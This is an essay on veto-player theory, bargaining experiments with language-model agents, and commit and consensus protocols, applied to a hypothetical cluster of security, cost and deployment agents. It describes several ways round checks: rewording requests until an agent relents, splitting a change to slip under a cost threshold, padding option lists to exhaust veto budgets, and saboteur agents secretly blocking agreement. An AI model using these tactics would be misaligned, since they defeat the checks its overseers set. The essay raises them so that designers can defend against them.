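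Relaxing a unanimity rule can have a large effect. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Community, whose governments decided unanimously in practice until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

Majority voting can cycle when there are several issues. Tsebelis shows that if three voters' ideal points do not lie on one straight line, a majority can defeat any status quo. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. On the cluster, replacing three vetoes with a two-out-of-three vote could turn gridlock into livelock, with the agents changing the configuration every hour and eventually returning to the original one. A minimum time between changes to the same settings would slow the cycle but also delay urgent fixes.

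### How well the theory predicts legislation

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis tested his theory on 75 significant laws about working time and conditions that 15 Western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. He found fewer such laws where the governing parties were further apart, but the effect was modest. According to Ganghof, the most divided government passed about one law fewer than a single-party government, and the result is not statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom.

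Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They extracted about 5,600 reforms from more than 1,000 country reports covering 13 countries over some 20 years, and compared the number of reforms each year with the distance between the governing parties on a left–right scale. Across all governments, the distance made no detectable difference. In "minimal winning" cabinets, where the coalition would lose its majority if any one party left, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year at the smallest distance to 14 at the largest.

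Subgroup results deserve some suspicion, but this one had an explanation and a precedent in Tsebelis's data, where the effect was also significant only for minimal winning cabinets. In a larger coalition, the other parties can outvote a surplus party, and a minority government needs votes from the opposition. Angelova and colleagues counted all governing parties and no opposition parties as veto players, so their list was most accurate for minimal winning cabinets. The theory seems to work best when the analyst knows who can actually block a change. This is encouraging for systems of agents, because a permissions file can list exactly which agents have a veto.

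Pressure to act matters as well as the ability to agree. Angelova and colleagues also found about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and more when a new government's views were further from its predecessors'.

The number of changes that pass can also mislead. Tsebelis found that countries with many veto players passed fewer significant laws but more laws overall. A cluster in gridlock over its main settings might likewise approve many trivial changes, so an operator should track the important proposals separately.

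Ganghof's main criticism is that the predictions depend on preferences nobody can observe. Researchers infer them from party manifestos, expert ratings or, worst of all, the behaviour they are trying to explain. An analyst with enough freedom to decide what each player wanted can explain any outcome by somebody's veto. Ganghof doubts that Tsebelis's test could have refuted the theory, because readers would have blamed a failure on the crude left–right scores.

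Ganghof also questions whether players accept any improvement, however small. An opposition party may refuse a bill it mildly likes because the government would get the credit. He describes this with a "sacrifice ratio", the greatest distance from its ideal that a player will accept, divided by the distance from its ideal to the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is 1. Suppose logs are now kept for 12 days, and the cost agent's ideal is 2 days and its ratio is 0.6. It then accepts at most 8 days, so the winset shrinks from 6–12 days to 6–8. With a ratio of 0.3 it accepts at most 5 days, which the security agent refuses, so logs are still kept for 12 days although all three agents want fewer. Bargaining experiments show how often people and models hold out in this way.

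Tsebelis declines to say whether stability is good, because that depends on whether the status quo is good. A designer can decide how much stability each setting needs. Rules about who may read customer data should rarely change, so it makes sense to give agents with very different aims a veto over them. The number of machines has to change with demand, so a single agent can set it within a budget.

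### The tragedy of the anticommons

Vetoes can also leave a resource idle even when each agent would allow its use at a price. The legal scholar Michael Heller described this problem in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). In Moscow after the fall of communism, many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to sell a shop, lease it, collect the rent and decide who occupied it, and a trader needed all of them to agree. An anticommons like this goes to waste because too many people have the right to exclude others, whereas a commons, such as a shared pasture, may be exhausted because too many people have the right to use it.

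A standard pricing calculation shows why this can happen even when every owner wants to make a deal. Suppose 100 jobs would use a machine if it were free, and each extra credit in the price drives one job away. A single owner earns most by charging 50 credits, which attracts 50 jobs and brings in 2,500 credits. If three owners must each give permission and each sets its own fee, each earns most by charging 25 credits when the other two also charge 25. The total price is then 75 credits, only 25 jobs run, and the owners together earn 1,875 credits. They earn less than the single owner because each sets its fee without counting the revenue the other two lose when that fee drives jobs away.

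People may do worse than this calculation suggests. *From "Tragedy" to "Disaster"* (Vanneste, Van Hiel, Parisi and Depoorter, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants behaved more selfishly when they held rights to exclude others than when they held rights to use a common resource, although economic models treat the two situations as symmetrical. The participants were people dealing with money, so the result shows that the problem can be worse than economic models predict, but not how language models would behave.

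On the cluster, the fee might be a set of conditions. The security agent might ask for two extra tests, the cost agent for a spending report, and the deployment agent for a rehearsal. Each request may be reasonable, but together they may make the change not worth doing. One remedy is to have a single agent collect the conditions and limit their combined burden. Conditions that address a real danger should not count towards that limit.

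### Vetoes on a budget

A different approach gives each participant a limited amount of blocking power. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a group can decide which options are acceptable before choosing among them. Each of n voters ranks the options and marks the ones she approves. In effect, each voter holds 1/n of the total blocking power, so a group of s voters can exclude up to s/n of the options, whatever everyone else does.

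In the basic version of the rule, a group of s out of n agents blocks an option if none of them approves of it and the share of options they all rank above it is greater than 1 − s/n. With three agents and ten options, a single agent can block an option if it prefers at least seven others, so it can block its bottom three. Two agents need only four options that they both prefer.

Suppose the agents must choose a whole number of days, from 1 to 10, to keep logs, and each agent approves of settings within two days of its ideal. No setting has everyone's approval, so nothing passes with full vetoes. With veto budgets, the cost agent blocks 8, 9 and 10, the security agent blocks 1, 2 and 3, and the deployment agent blocks 1, 9 and 10. Settings from 4 to 7 remain.

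The basic rule can accept unpopular options. Dong and colleagues tested it on 319 cases in which people had rated four AI answers to an ethical question. In 52 of them, it accepted an answer that fewer than half of the raters had approved. Simple majority approval, by contrast, accepted an answer in 50 cases that a minority should have been able to block with its budget.

Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, avoided both faults on all five datasets they used. It compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve the option, so s of the n voters, up to half of them, can exclude s/(n − s) of the options. In a group of 100, ten voters can exclude about 11% of the options and forty can exclude about 67%. The rule never accepts an option that fewer than half approve, but it doesn't always end gridlock. In the example with the logs, it blocks all ten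 settings.

Veto budgets work better for disagreements over preference than for safety limits. In the example, the security agent disapproves of 4, 5 and 6 days but cannot block them. If the law required at least 7 days, three of the four surviving settings would be illegal. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters report their views truthfully. The basic rule can also be manipulated if one agent writes the list of options. An agent that wanted short retention could add ten absurd settings, such as keeping logs for one minute or two minutes. The security agent would then use up its budget on those and could no longer block 3 days by itself. A designer who uses veto budgets should set the list independently and remove anything that breaks a hard rule before the agents start blocking.

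### Checking written limits before launch

A designer can apply this theory more directly than a political scientist can, because the designer may set the agents' limits. If the security agent requires at least 7 days of logs and the cost agent allows at most 6, no setting is acceptable to both, however long they discuss it. A program can check for such conflicts before launch and whenever somebody edits a limit.

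When each agent's limit is an unbroken range on a single scale, the program only has to compare agents two at a time. If every pair of ranges overlaps, they all share at least one point, so any gridlock comes from a pair that doesn't overlap. With two issues, the program must check every group of three instead of every pair. By Helly's theorem, convex regions of a plane (regions without dents or holes) all share a point if every three of them do. The program can then report which two or three limits conflict, and a human can decide which one to change.

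A player in Tsebelis's model compares each proposal with the status quo, but an agent that literally applies a written limit, such as "at least 7 days", checks the proposal only against that limit. If the cluster now keeps logs for 4 days, the agent will veto an increase to 6 and leave the cluster at 4. Whoever writes the limit should specify whether the agent may accept an improvement that still falls short.

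The designer also has to check that the list of vetoes is complete and that agents cannot get round them. Tsebelis recalls that when President Mitterrand refused to sign the French government's ordinances, the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. A deployment agent might similarly split one expensive change into several that each fall below the cost agent's threshold. The permission system should therefore add up the costs of related changes.

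These predictions assume that each agent's limits stay fixed. Ganghof notes that if preferences changed constantly, an observer could never tell whether a player had accepted a proposal because it lacked power or because it had changed its mind. Even governments can change what they will accept. After the US tax reform of 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand also cut taxes on companies and high earners, and Ganghof argues that the US reform had changed finance ministers' beliefs about what their tax rates would achieve.

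The limits on what a language model will accept can shift with much less cause. The same security agent might refuse 6 days of logs after reading about a recent break-in but accept 6 days when the request opens with the storage bill. A winset calculated from its instructions may then predict gridlock that never happens, or an agreement that fails. A proposer can also exploit this by rewording a request until the agent accepts it. A formula for friction between agents isn't a safe substitute for testing either. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) proposed one that combined the agents' stakes, how well their aims aligned and how much information they lacked, but in the paper's simulations, a model that treated these factors separately predicted the results better.

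A designer can measure how far an agent's limits move by presenting the same proposal in many wordings, with different material earlier in the prompt, and recording how often the agent accepts. If it accepts 6 days in nearly every version and 5 in almost none, the designer can treat the limit as lying between them. If its answers are mixed from 3 days to 9, the agent has no usable limit and the calculation is of little use. When a limit can be expressed as a number, it is safer to have an ordinary program enforce it and use the model for questions that need judgement, such as whether a log contains customer data. The program will apply the 7-day minimum however persuasive the request is, but it still depends on the model's answer about what the log contains.

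## Getting agents with vetoes to an agreement

Agents with vetoes often miss deals that all of them would prefer to the fallback. The agent that makes the offers may never propose such a deal, an agent may turn down a reasonable share hoping for a larger one, or the agents may haggle until time runs out. Veto-player theory doesn't predict these failures, because it assumes that the proposer picks its favourite among the deals that can pass.

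### Good offers that never reach a vote

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play three representatives and told each to get the best payoff for its own group. Each game had four plans with known payoffs, and one of the plans was the fallback. One representative publicly requested a plan, another (the proposer) chose a single plan to put to the vote, and then all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received its fallback payoff. These were the payoffs in the game that Ali calls case 00:

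| | P3 (fallback) | P1 (requested) | P2 (offered) | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's group | 41 | 51 | 77 | 57 |
| Requesting group | 42 | 58 | 33 | 47 |
| Third group | 42 | 60 | 71 | 50 |
| Groups that gain | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The requesting representative asked for P1, but the proposer offered P2, under which the requesting group would have lost 9 points. The requesting representative voted no and the other two voted yes. P2 would have passed under majority rule, but the vote had to be unanimous, so everyone got the fallback. P2 would have given the proposer's group the most points, but that group ended up with 41. P4 would have given it 57 and still left the other two groups better off than the fallback.

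The requesting representative had asked for a plan that would have left the three groups 10, 16 and 18 points better off, but an operator who read only the voting record would conclude that it had blocked a deal. A system should therefore log requests and offers as well as votes, or an engineer may take the veto away from the wrong agent.

Ali played 60 such games, each with two copies of the proposer. Both copies saw all the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, as in the last row of the table. The copy with these counts reached an agreement that helped everyone in 31 of the 60 games, compared with 6 for the copy without them, a difference of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). Both copies succeeded in 5 games, only the copy with the counts in 26, only the copy without them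 in 1, and neither in 28.

Across the 120 votes, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, without seeing the counts. In the other 83, the offer would have reduced the losing group's points, and that group's representative vetoed it. This accuracy is partly a result of the design, because each voter saw its own payoff next to its fallback, and Ali used the model only after it had passed a screening test that included such votes. A smaller model had failed the test.

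With the counts, the model offered a mutual gain in 31 of 60 games. A proposer picking at random would do about as well, because two of the four plans helped everyone. Without the counts, the model did far worse. Even with them, it offered the mutual gain that benefited its own group more in only 14 games, and the one its peer had requested in 17. It may have picked any plan marked "3" without predicting how the others would vote.

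Always voting on the requested plan would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games, because the representative at risk of a loss requested a mutually beneficial plan every time. Ali did not test that rule or the random one with actual votes.

In an earlier study, Ali had GPT-4.1 play 12 games in which interests conflicted and only one of eight plans, the compromise, helped everyone. Each game ran twice under each voting rule, with and without the other representatives' messages. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, each at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, both of which helped everyone, so no group lost but all were usually left with the fallback. A right to have requests voted on would not have helped, because the other representatives never nominated the compromise in their 24 counteroffers under unanimity. Ali then replayed the 12 unanimity games, adding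 a count of the gainers and an instruction to assume that voters support a gain and oppose a loss. Proposals of the compromise rose from one to nine, but the replayed offers were not put to a vote.

All these games had known payoffs, a short list of plans, one final offer and one model in every role. Ali used only one model, and only a unanimity rule, to test how the counts of who gains affected actual votes. If payoffs were private, agents would have to report them before a program could count who gains, and they might not report them honestly.

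### Holding out for a larger share

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that unanimity encourages each member to withhold agreement until the others make concessions. Miller and Vanberg tested this on students at Oxford in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10% whenever a proposal failed. Each player could expect a third of the remaining 90% in the next round, so an offer of 30% should in theory have been just enough to win a vote.

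Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. This is partly because the proposer needed both other votes under unanimity and only one under majority rule. But individuals were also more likely to reject offers at about the theoretical level, turning down 64% under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. The rule made no detectable difference for better offers. Miller and Vanberg suggest that people give way more readily under majority rule because the other two can leave them out of the next deal.

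Holding out earned these students very little. In the 22 cases under unanimity where someone voted against the proposal that counted, the rejected offer averaged 28% and the next offer to that person averaged 32%. But the total to be divided had fallen from £20 to £18 by then, so the offer rose only from about £5.60 to £5.76.

In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) let three players propose or accept a division of money at any moment instead of taking turns. The money shrank by 10% every ten seconds. Players still delayed under unanimity, so turn-taking had not caused the delay.

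| | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to agree | 8.3 seconds | 24.0 seconds |
| Money lost to delay | 4% | 15% |
| Agreements on an equal three-way split | 14% | 90% |

These losses mean that the average player received 32% of the original sum under majority rule and 28% under unanimity. But 72% of the majority agreements gave one player nothing. Those players were no worse off than if the talks had failed, whereas a majority on the cluster could ship a release with a security hole. The experiments therefore measure the losses a veto causes better than the harm it prevents.

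Delay can also be worthwhile. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, studied bargaining over a sum that might grow. In theory, a group under majority rule can settle too early, while a group under unanimity rule waits whenever waiting is worthwhile. Their laboratory results supported this. A unanimity rule could likewise stop two agents from rushing out a release the day before a better one is ready.

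Some agents may not want any deal. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated packages that needed four votes, and one agent secretly tried to prevent agreement. If the saboteur always refuses, a package can still pass, but it needs the votes of all four other agents, so each of them effectively has a veto. Agreement rates ranged from 41.5% to 99.5%, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering.

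GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning had the highest agreement rate, but that rate was also the least trustworthy. Sarker and colleagues put its rate of invalid agreements, in which an agent accepted less than its own fallback, at 67.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning agreed 94.5% of the time, with an invalid rate of 0.5%. A designer who chose a model by agreement rate alone would pick one that often accepts deals it should refuse.

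When the agents rated one another after each game, they identified the saboteur within a few games. The ratings raised agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the prompt explained how to use them. Similarly, Ali's proposers could have used the payoffs they had to count how many agents would gain.

### Agents that keep haggling

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied endless haggling in simulated consumer sales, using older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. A buyer agent with a fixed budget bargained over a car, a house or an electronic device with a seller agent that knew the wholesale cost. After each round, another model judged whether the buyer accepted, rejected or wanted to continue. Zhu and colleagues counted a "negotiation deadlock" when talks reached 30 rounds without an agreement or an explicit rejection. This is strictly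 a livelock, since both agents keep acting.

Most of these cases arose because an agent became fixated on continuing, typically a buyer that kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. The problem was most common among weaker buyer models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The lowest budget was 20% below the wholesale cost, so there was no price that both agents were allowed to accept, and the buyer should have walked away. The set-up made this worse because only the buyer's replies could end the talks, even when the seller had reached its limit.

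The models that failed to walk away also tended to accept bad deals. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of negotiations, and as a seller, it sold below cost in 7.9%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 2.2% and 0.7%. Pressing a weak agent to conclude a negotiation could therefore turn a harmless stall into a loss.

More recent models nearly always reach agreement on a simple deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, each limited to ten rounds. The agents knew the costs and the rules, but only the buyer knew how strong demand was. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. The delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, given the delay costs set in the prompts. The most capable models haggled longest, at 3.25 rounds,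 but always reached a deal and never accepted a loss. The weakest accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations. A round takes only seconds, so the extra rounds matter mainly when they hold up something valuable, such as a locked test environment.

Negotiations fail much more often in less tidy settings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller agent that had to divide a limited number of messages among three buyers. One buyer could always afford the full list price, so a profitable deal always existed. Yet early in training, after the seller had learned not to sell at a loss, about 54% of negotiations ended without a deal. Further training reduced this to about 38%. The seller at first made more deals by selling barely above cost to whichever buyer was easiest to close with, and only later learned to find the best buyer.

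*Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) distinguishes correct impasses, where no acceptable deal exists, from those where the agents failed to find one. When a deal did exist, the agents missed it in 42% to 70% of negotiations, depending on the message format. The reason varied between models. Under one format, a pair of small models ran out of turns in 106 of 119 negotiations, while another pair never did and usually declared an impasse instead. A higher turn limit might help the first pair but would not help the second.

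Some recorded failures are agreements that the software missed. In a test of 30 negotiations, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recorded three failures, but in two of them the agents had agreed on a division. One agent never used the word "ACCEPT", and another put it on the wrong line. A system should have agents record acceptance in a fixed field that identifies the exact proposal. Otherwise, it may impose the fallback on agents that have already settled.

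### Who gains from delay

A single veto in a group tends to benefit whoever holds it. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) compared committees with and without one veto player. Those with a veto player took longer to decide, and the members without a veto were much more willing to compromise. Miller and Vanberg report that veto players in the same experiment received larger shares whether or not they made the proposal. The experiment covered both urgent and patient bargaining, with the money shrinking by 50% after each failed proposal in one version and by 5% in the other (Sung, 2007, *Dissertation abstract*).

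*Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) shows that members without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium. If the security agent were the only one with a veto over how to divide computing time, the other two could compete for its support by offering it more and more of that time. That is a good reason to limit its veto to security questions.

When every agent has a veto, the one with the best fallback has the advantage. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017), three players divided 100 tokens. After each failed proposal, the talks had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, which would leave each player with a fixed fallback payment. Under unanimity, the theory predicts that each player i gets rᵢ + (100 − R)/3 on average, where rᵢ is that player's fallback and R is the sum of all three fallbacks.

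Suppose the agents on the cluster must divide 100 hours of computing. If the talks fail, the security agent gets 60 hours and the other two get none. Agreement adds 40 hours, which the formula divides equally, so the security agent expects about 73 hours and the others about 13 each. If the fallback instead split the same 60 hours equally, each agent would expect about 33. Whoever writes the fallback therefore determines much of the division before the talks begin.

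The experiment's results went in the predicted direction. The player with the highest fallback did best under unanimity, while under majority rule the others more often left that player out. But proposals under unanimity failed very often, especially when the fallbacks were unequal, and some players turned down offers that would have left them better off. Unequal fallbacks may therefore cause delay as well as an unequal division.

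A fallback can also shift over time. Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* analyses a committee whose latest agreement stays in force until the members reach a new one. In theory, the veto player eventually takes almost everything, because it can block any loss and accept every gain. This happens more slowly if the veto player has less control over the agenda. On the cluster, falling back each week to a fixed division, instead of last week's, would stop such gains from building up.

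In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience written into the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. An owner can tell an agent to act patient however much delay hurts the owner, although the best setting depended on the agent's role and model. The talks lasted longest, at 3.39 rounds, when both agents were told to be patient, so the whole system may slow down if each owner tries to gain an edge this way.

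Controlling the agenda helps a proposer most when nobody else can propose. Proposers in Miller and Vanberg's majority games often kept 60% and gave 40% to one partner. In Tremewan and Vanberg's experiment, where anyone could propose at any time, equal splits were the most common result, and in most unequal splits under majority rule the proposer got less than a partner did.

Naming a price first can also help, though the evidence is mixed. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was the buyer of a camera and paid an average of $435 when it made the first offer, and $455 or $470 when the seller did. Another buyer also paid less when it went first, but a third paid slightly more.

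### Choosing the rules for the talks

A designer can reduce the proposer's power without weakening anyone's veto by letting every agent put a plan to a vote. Before the fallback takes effect, each agent submits one complete plan without seeing the others'. A program removes any plan that breaks a hard limit, and the agents vote on each remaining plan. If several plans pass unanimously, the program picks one at random.

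In case 00, the requesting representative would submit P1 and it would pass, provided the votes followed the payoffs. A shrewd proposer would submit P4, which would also pass. The proposer's group would then expect 54 points on average, instead of the 41 it actually got. This procedure is safer than counting silence as approval, because nothing takes effect unless every agent votes for it. Each plan should go to a vote only once, since repeated votes give a bad plan more chances to pass by mistake.

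Forcing a vote doesn't help if every agent submits a greedy plan, which the GPT-4.1 games suggest can happen. If the payoffs are known, a program can search for plans that benefit every agent and add them to the ballot. If the payoffs are private, each agent can state the least it would accept, but this gives it a reason to exaggerate. It is worth checking these stated limits independently where the facts allow, for example by comparing them with the real cost of storing logs.

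Free discussion might help as well. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Tergiman in which letting people communicate eliminated costly delays when agreement had to be unanimous. It is less clear that language models benefit. Seeing the other representatives' messages did not detectably change how much GPT-4.1 conceded in Ali's games, and the buyers in the consumer-sales study stalled even though they could talk freely.

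Agents also need a way to object without blocking. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) found that majority rule with a veto option pooled voters' information better than a unanimity requirement. Under such a rule, a release needs a majority and no vetoes. The cost agent can vote against a slightly wasteful release and save its veto for one that would exhaust the budget, so its mild doubts still count but can't stop a release on their own.

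A deadline ends the haggling, but it also lets the last proposer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Choosing the last proposer at random, or ending the talks at an unpredictable moment, prevents any agent from planning around that advantage. When Miller and colleagues ended talks unpredictably, however, proposals that needed unanimous approval still often failed. The deadline should allow somewhat more time than successful talks usually take in testing. Either agent should also be able to declare an impasse early, so that a seller already at its minimum price doesn't have to keep answering the same request.

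Finally, the fallback should be safe, and no agent should gain by waiting for it. For a routine release, the cluster can keep running the last approved version. If the security agent would get extra computing time whenever a release failed, it would have a reason to object to good ones. But a fallback that punishes everyone is no better, because it pushes the security agent to approve a release it believes is unsafe. If the agents fail to agree, they should lose only things they can safely trade, such as computing time or convenience.

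## Running a vote when an agent is silent or faulty

When an action needs every agent's consent, an agent that never answers blocks it as effectively as one that refuses. The other agents can't tell whether the silent one has crashed, has lost its connection or is still working through a difficult review. Every agent must also learn the same result, or some will act on an approval while others act on a refusal. Database engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because a transfer between two banks must change both accounts or neither.

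### Two-phase commit

Suppose a release on the cluster has three parts. The deployment agent switches to the new version, the security agent installs new access rules, and the cost agent raises the spending limit. Any one of these changes alone would break the service. The usual procedure for such cases is two-phase commit, which Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *Distributed Recovery*, describe in four steps:

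1. A coordinator, here a small program on the cluster, asks every participant to vote.
2. Each participant votes yes or no. A participant that votes no cancels its own part immediately.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells everyone to go ahead. Otherwise, it tells them to cancel.
4. Each participant that voted yes waits for the decision and carries it out.

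Each participant can veto the action until it votes yes. A yes vote is a promise to go ahead if the coordinator says so, and the participant can't withdraw it. Bernstein and colleagues call the time between voting yes and learning the decision the "uncertainty period".

Before the decision, silence can safely count as a no. If the request to vote never reaches an agent, the agent can cancel, because nothing can go ahead without its yes. The coordinator can also cancel if a vote doesn't arrive. But suppose the security agent has voted yes and then hears nothing. It can't safely install the new rules, because the cost agent may have voted no, and it can't safely cancel, because the deployment agent may already have received the order to commit and switched versions.

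The security agent can ask the other participants. Any agent that knows the decision can pass it on, and any agent that hasn't voted yet can cancel the whole action. If every agent it can reach has also voted yes and is waiting, they are all stuck. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) gives an example with three sites, in which the coordinator and the second site crash after the third has voted. The second site might have committed just before it crashed, so the third has to wait with its data locked. On the cluster, nobody could change the access rules until the coordinator restarted, even to stop an attack.

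In two-phase commit, each participant saves a yes vote to permanent storage before sending it, so that after a restart it can still keep its promise to make the change. On the cluster, ordinary software rather than the language model should keep this record and enforce it. This is because two-phase commit assumes that a faulty participant stops, but a language model that has lost track of the conversation might keep running and cancel a change it had promised to make.

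### Removing the dependence on one coordinator

Skeen's solution, three-phase commit, adds a step before the final order. Once all the votes are yes, the coordinator sends everyone a "prepare to commit" message and orders the commit only after they acknowledge it. If the coordinator crashes and none of the surviving participants has received this message, they can safely cancel, because nobody can have committed yet.

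This works only if the network never fails and reliably reports which agents have crashed. If a broken link splits the agents into two groups, each may conclude that the other is dead. The group that received the extra message may then commit while the other cancels, which is usually worse than waiting. Bernstein and colleagues describe a second version that stays consistent when links break, but it can block. They point out that no commit protocol can rule out blocking if messages may fail to get through. Almost every system they knew of still used two-phase commit, because blocking was rare in practice.

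The Paxos Commit protocol, from Gray and Lamport's *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2004), instead stores the outcome in several places. It uses 2F + 1 recorders, called acceptors, and can make progress as long as F + 1 of them are working, so three recorders can tolerate the loss of one, and five the loss of two. Any two majorities share at least one recorder, so a replacement coordinator that consults a majority will find out about any decision its predecessor might have completed. Two-phase commit is the special case with F = 0. With five participants, protection against one failure raises the number of messages from 12 to 17.

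Paxos Commit records each participant's vote separately. If a participant is silent for too long, the coordinator tries to record a refusal on its behalf. The coordinator must first check with a majority of recorders, and if they may already have settled on a yes from that participant, it must keep the yes. It can never record a yes that the participant didn't send. A crashed participant can still cause the action to be cancelled, but the others learn the result and can release whatever they had locked.

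A system can also keep two-phase commit and make each participant more reliable by running it on several machines. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) recommends this where possible, and Google's Spanner database does it, according to *Consus* (2016). The machines stay consistent because they all compute the same result from the same input. Copies of a language model may not, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. It is therefore better to copy the record of an agent's vote than to run several copies of the agent and expect them to vote alike.

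### Why no protocol can guarantee a decision

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that under certain assumptions no protocol can guarantee that a group will ever agree on yes or no if even one member might stop without warning. They assumed that members follow fixed rules without random choices, have no clocks, and cannot tell a stopped member from a slow one. They also assumed that every message arrives intact but may take any length of time.

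The proof first shows that at least one set of starting votes leaves both outcomes possible. Suppose instead that the starting votes always determined the outcome. A set of votes that leads to yes can be changed, one member at a time, into a set that leads to no, so at some point changing a single member's vote must flip the outcome. But if that member is silent from the beginning, the others see the same thing in both cases and must reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption.

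Fischer and colleagues then show that whenever both outcomes are possible, the network can deliver any waiting message at a moment that keeps both possible. If the network keeps doing this, the group never decides, even though every message arrives and no member crashes. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow this, because it means the members cannot wait to hear from everyone.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that endless delay is likely. Real systems get round it by dropping one of its assumptions:

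- Timeouts assume that a working agent normally answers within some limit. If the limit is too short, a well-designed protocol loses time but never reaches two different decisions.
- Random choices can make the probability of never deciding zero, even though no fixed deadline is certain to be met.
- A single leader can push a decision through, but the group needs timeouts or randomness to choose the leader and to replace one that crashes.

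Language models often make random choices, so strictly the theorem doesn't cover them, but they may still fail to agree. A randomised protocol uses chance in a way that has been proved to lead to agreement, and there is no such proof for the randomness in a model's wording.

### Two rivals that keep cancelling each other

A group can also fail to decide because two of its members are too active. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) shows how this happens in Paxos, the agreement method behind Paxos Commit. A proposer first picks a number and asks a majority of recorders to promise to ignore any proposal with a lower number. Once they promise, it sends them a value to accept.

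Suppose the deployment agent wants to schedule maintenance for 2 a.m. and the security agent wants 3 a.m. The deployment agent gets promises for number 1. The security agent then gets promises for number 2 before the deployment agent can send its value, so the recorders ignore "2 a.m." when it arrives. The deployment agent tries again and gets promises for number 3 before "3 a.m." arrives, so the recorders ignore that too. This livelock can continue indefinitely, even though both agents and all the recorders follow the rules.

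When two agents keep interrupting each other's proposals, random delays usually end the livelock quickly. Suppose a proposal takes d seconds to complete and each agent waits a random time between 0 and W seconds before trying again. The chance that they start at least d seconds apart, so that the first can finish without interruption, is (1 − d/W)². With d = 1 and W = 10, that chance is 81%, and the chance of five collisions in a row is about 1 in 4,000. A program should generate the delays, because two copies of one model may produce the same "random" number.

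Lamport's own remedy is to let only one agent, the leader, make proposals. If the leader election fails and two agents both believe they are in charge, they can delay each other, but the recorders will still never settle on two different values. However, a leader can usually choose which value to propose, which gives it the same advantage as controlling the agenda in bargaining. On the cluster, a neutral program could act as leader and take proposals in the order they arrive.

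### What happens when language models try to agree

These protocols specify exactly what each participant must do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement by talking instead. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of these starting numbers. Unlike the agents in the bargaining experiments, these agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent announced a number with a short justification, saw what the others had announced, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

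Only 41.6% of 600 runs without saboteurs ended in valid agreement, meaning the game stopped with every agent holding the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failures were stalls in which the agents ran out of rounds.

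The wording of the prompt also mattered. In runs with no saboteurs, Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement 59.1% of the time when the prompt warned that there might be some and 75.4% of the time when it didn't, and it took about half as long without the warning. Berdoz and colleagues attribute the difference to the mention of saboteurs, but the prompt without the warning also assured the agents that everyone was honest, which may explain some of it.

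Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The saboteurs could propose any number and argue for it, but they had to send everyone the same message and couldn't impersonate others. The success rate collapsed with even one saboteur. Nearly all the failures were stalls, and the honest agents rarely stopped on a wrong result.

This is partly because the stopping rule counts saboteurs as part of the group, so each one that refuses to stop leaves the honest agents less room to disagree.

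| Saboteurs | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out without blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
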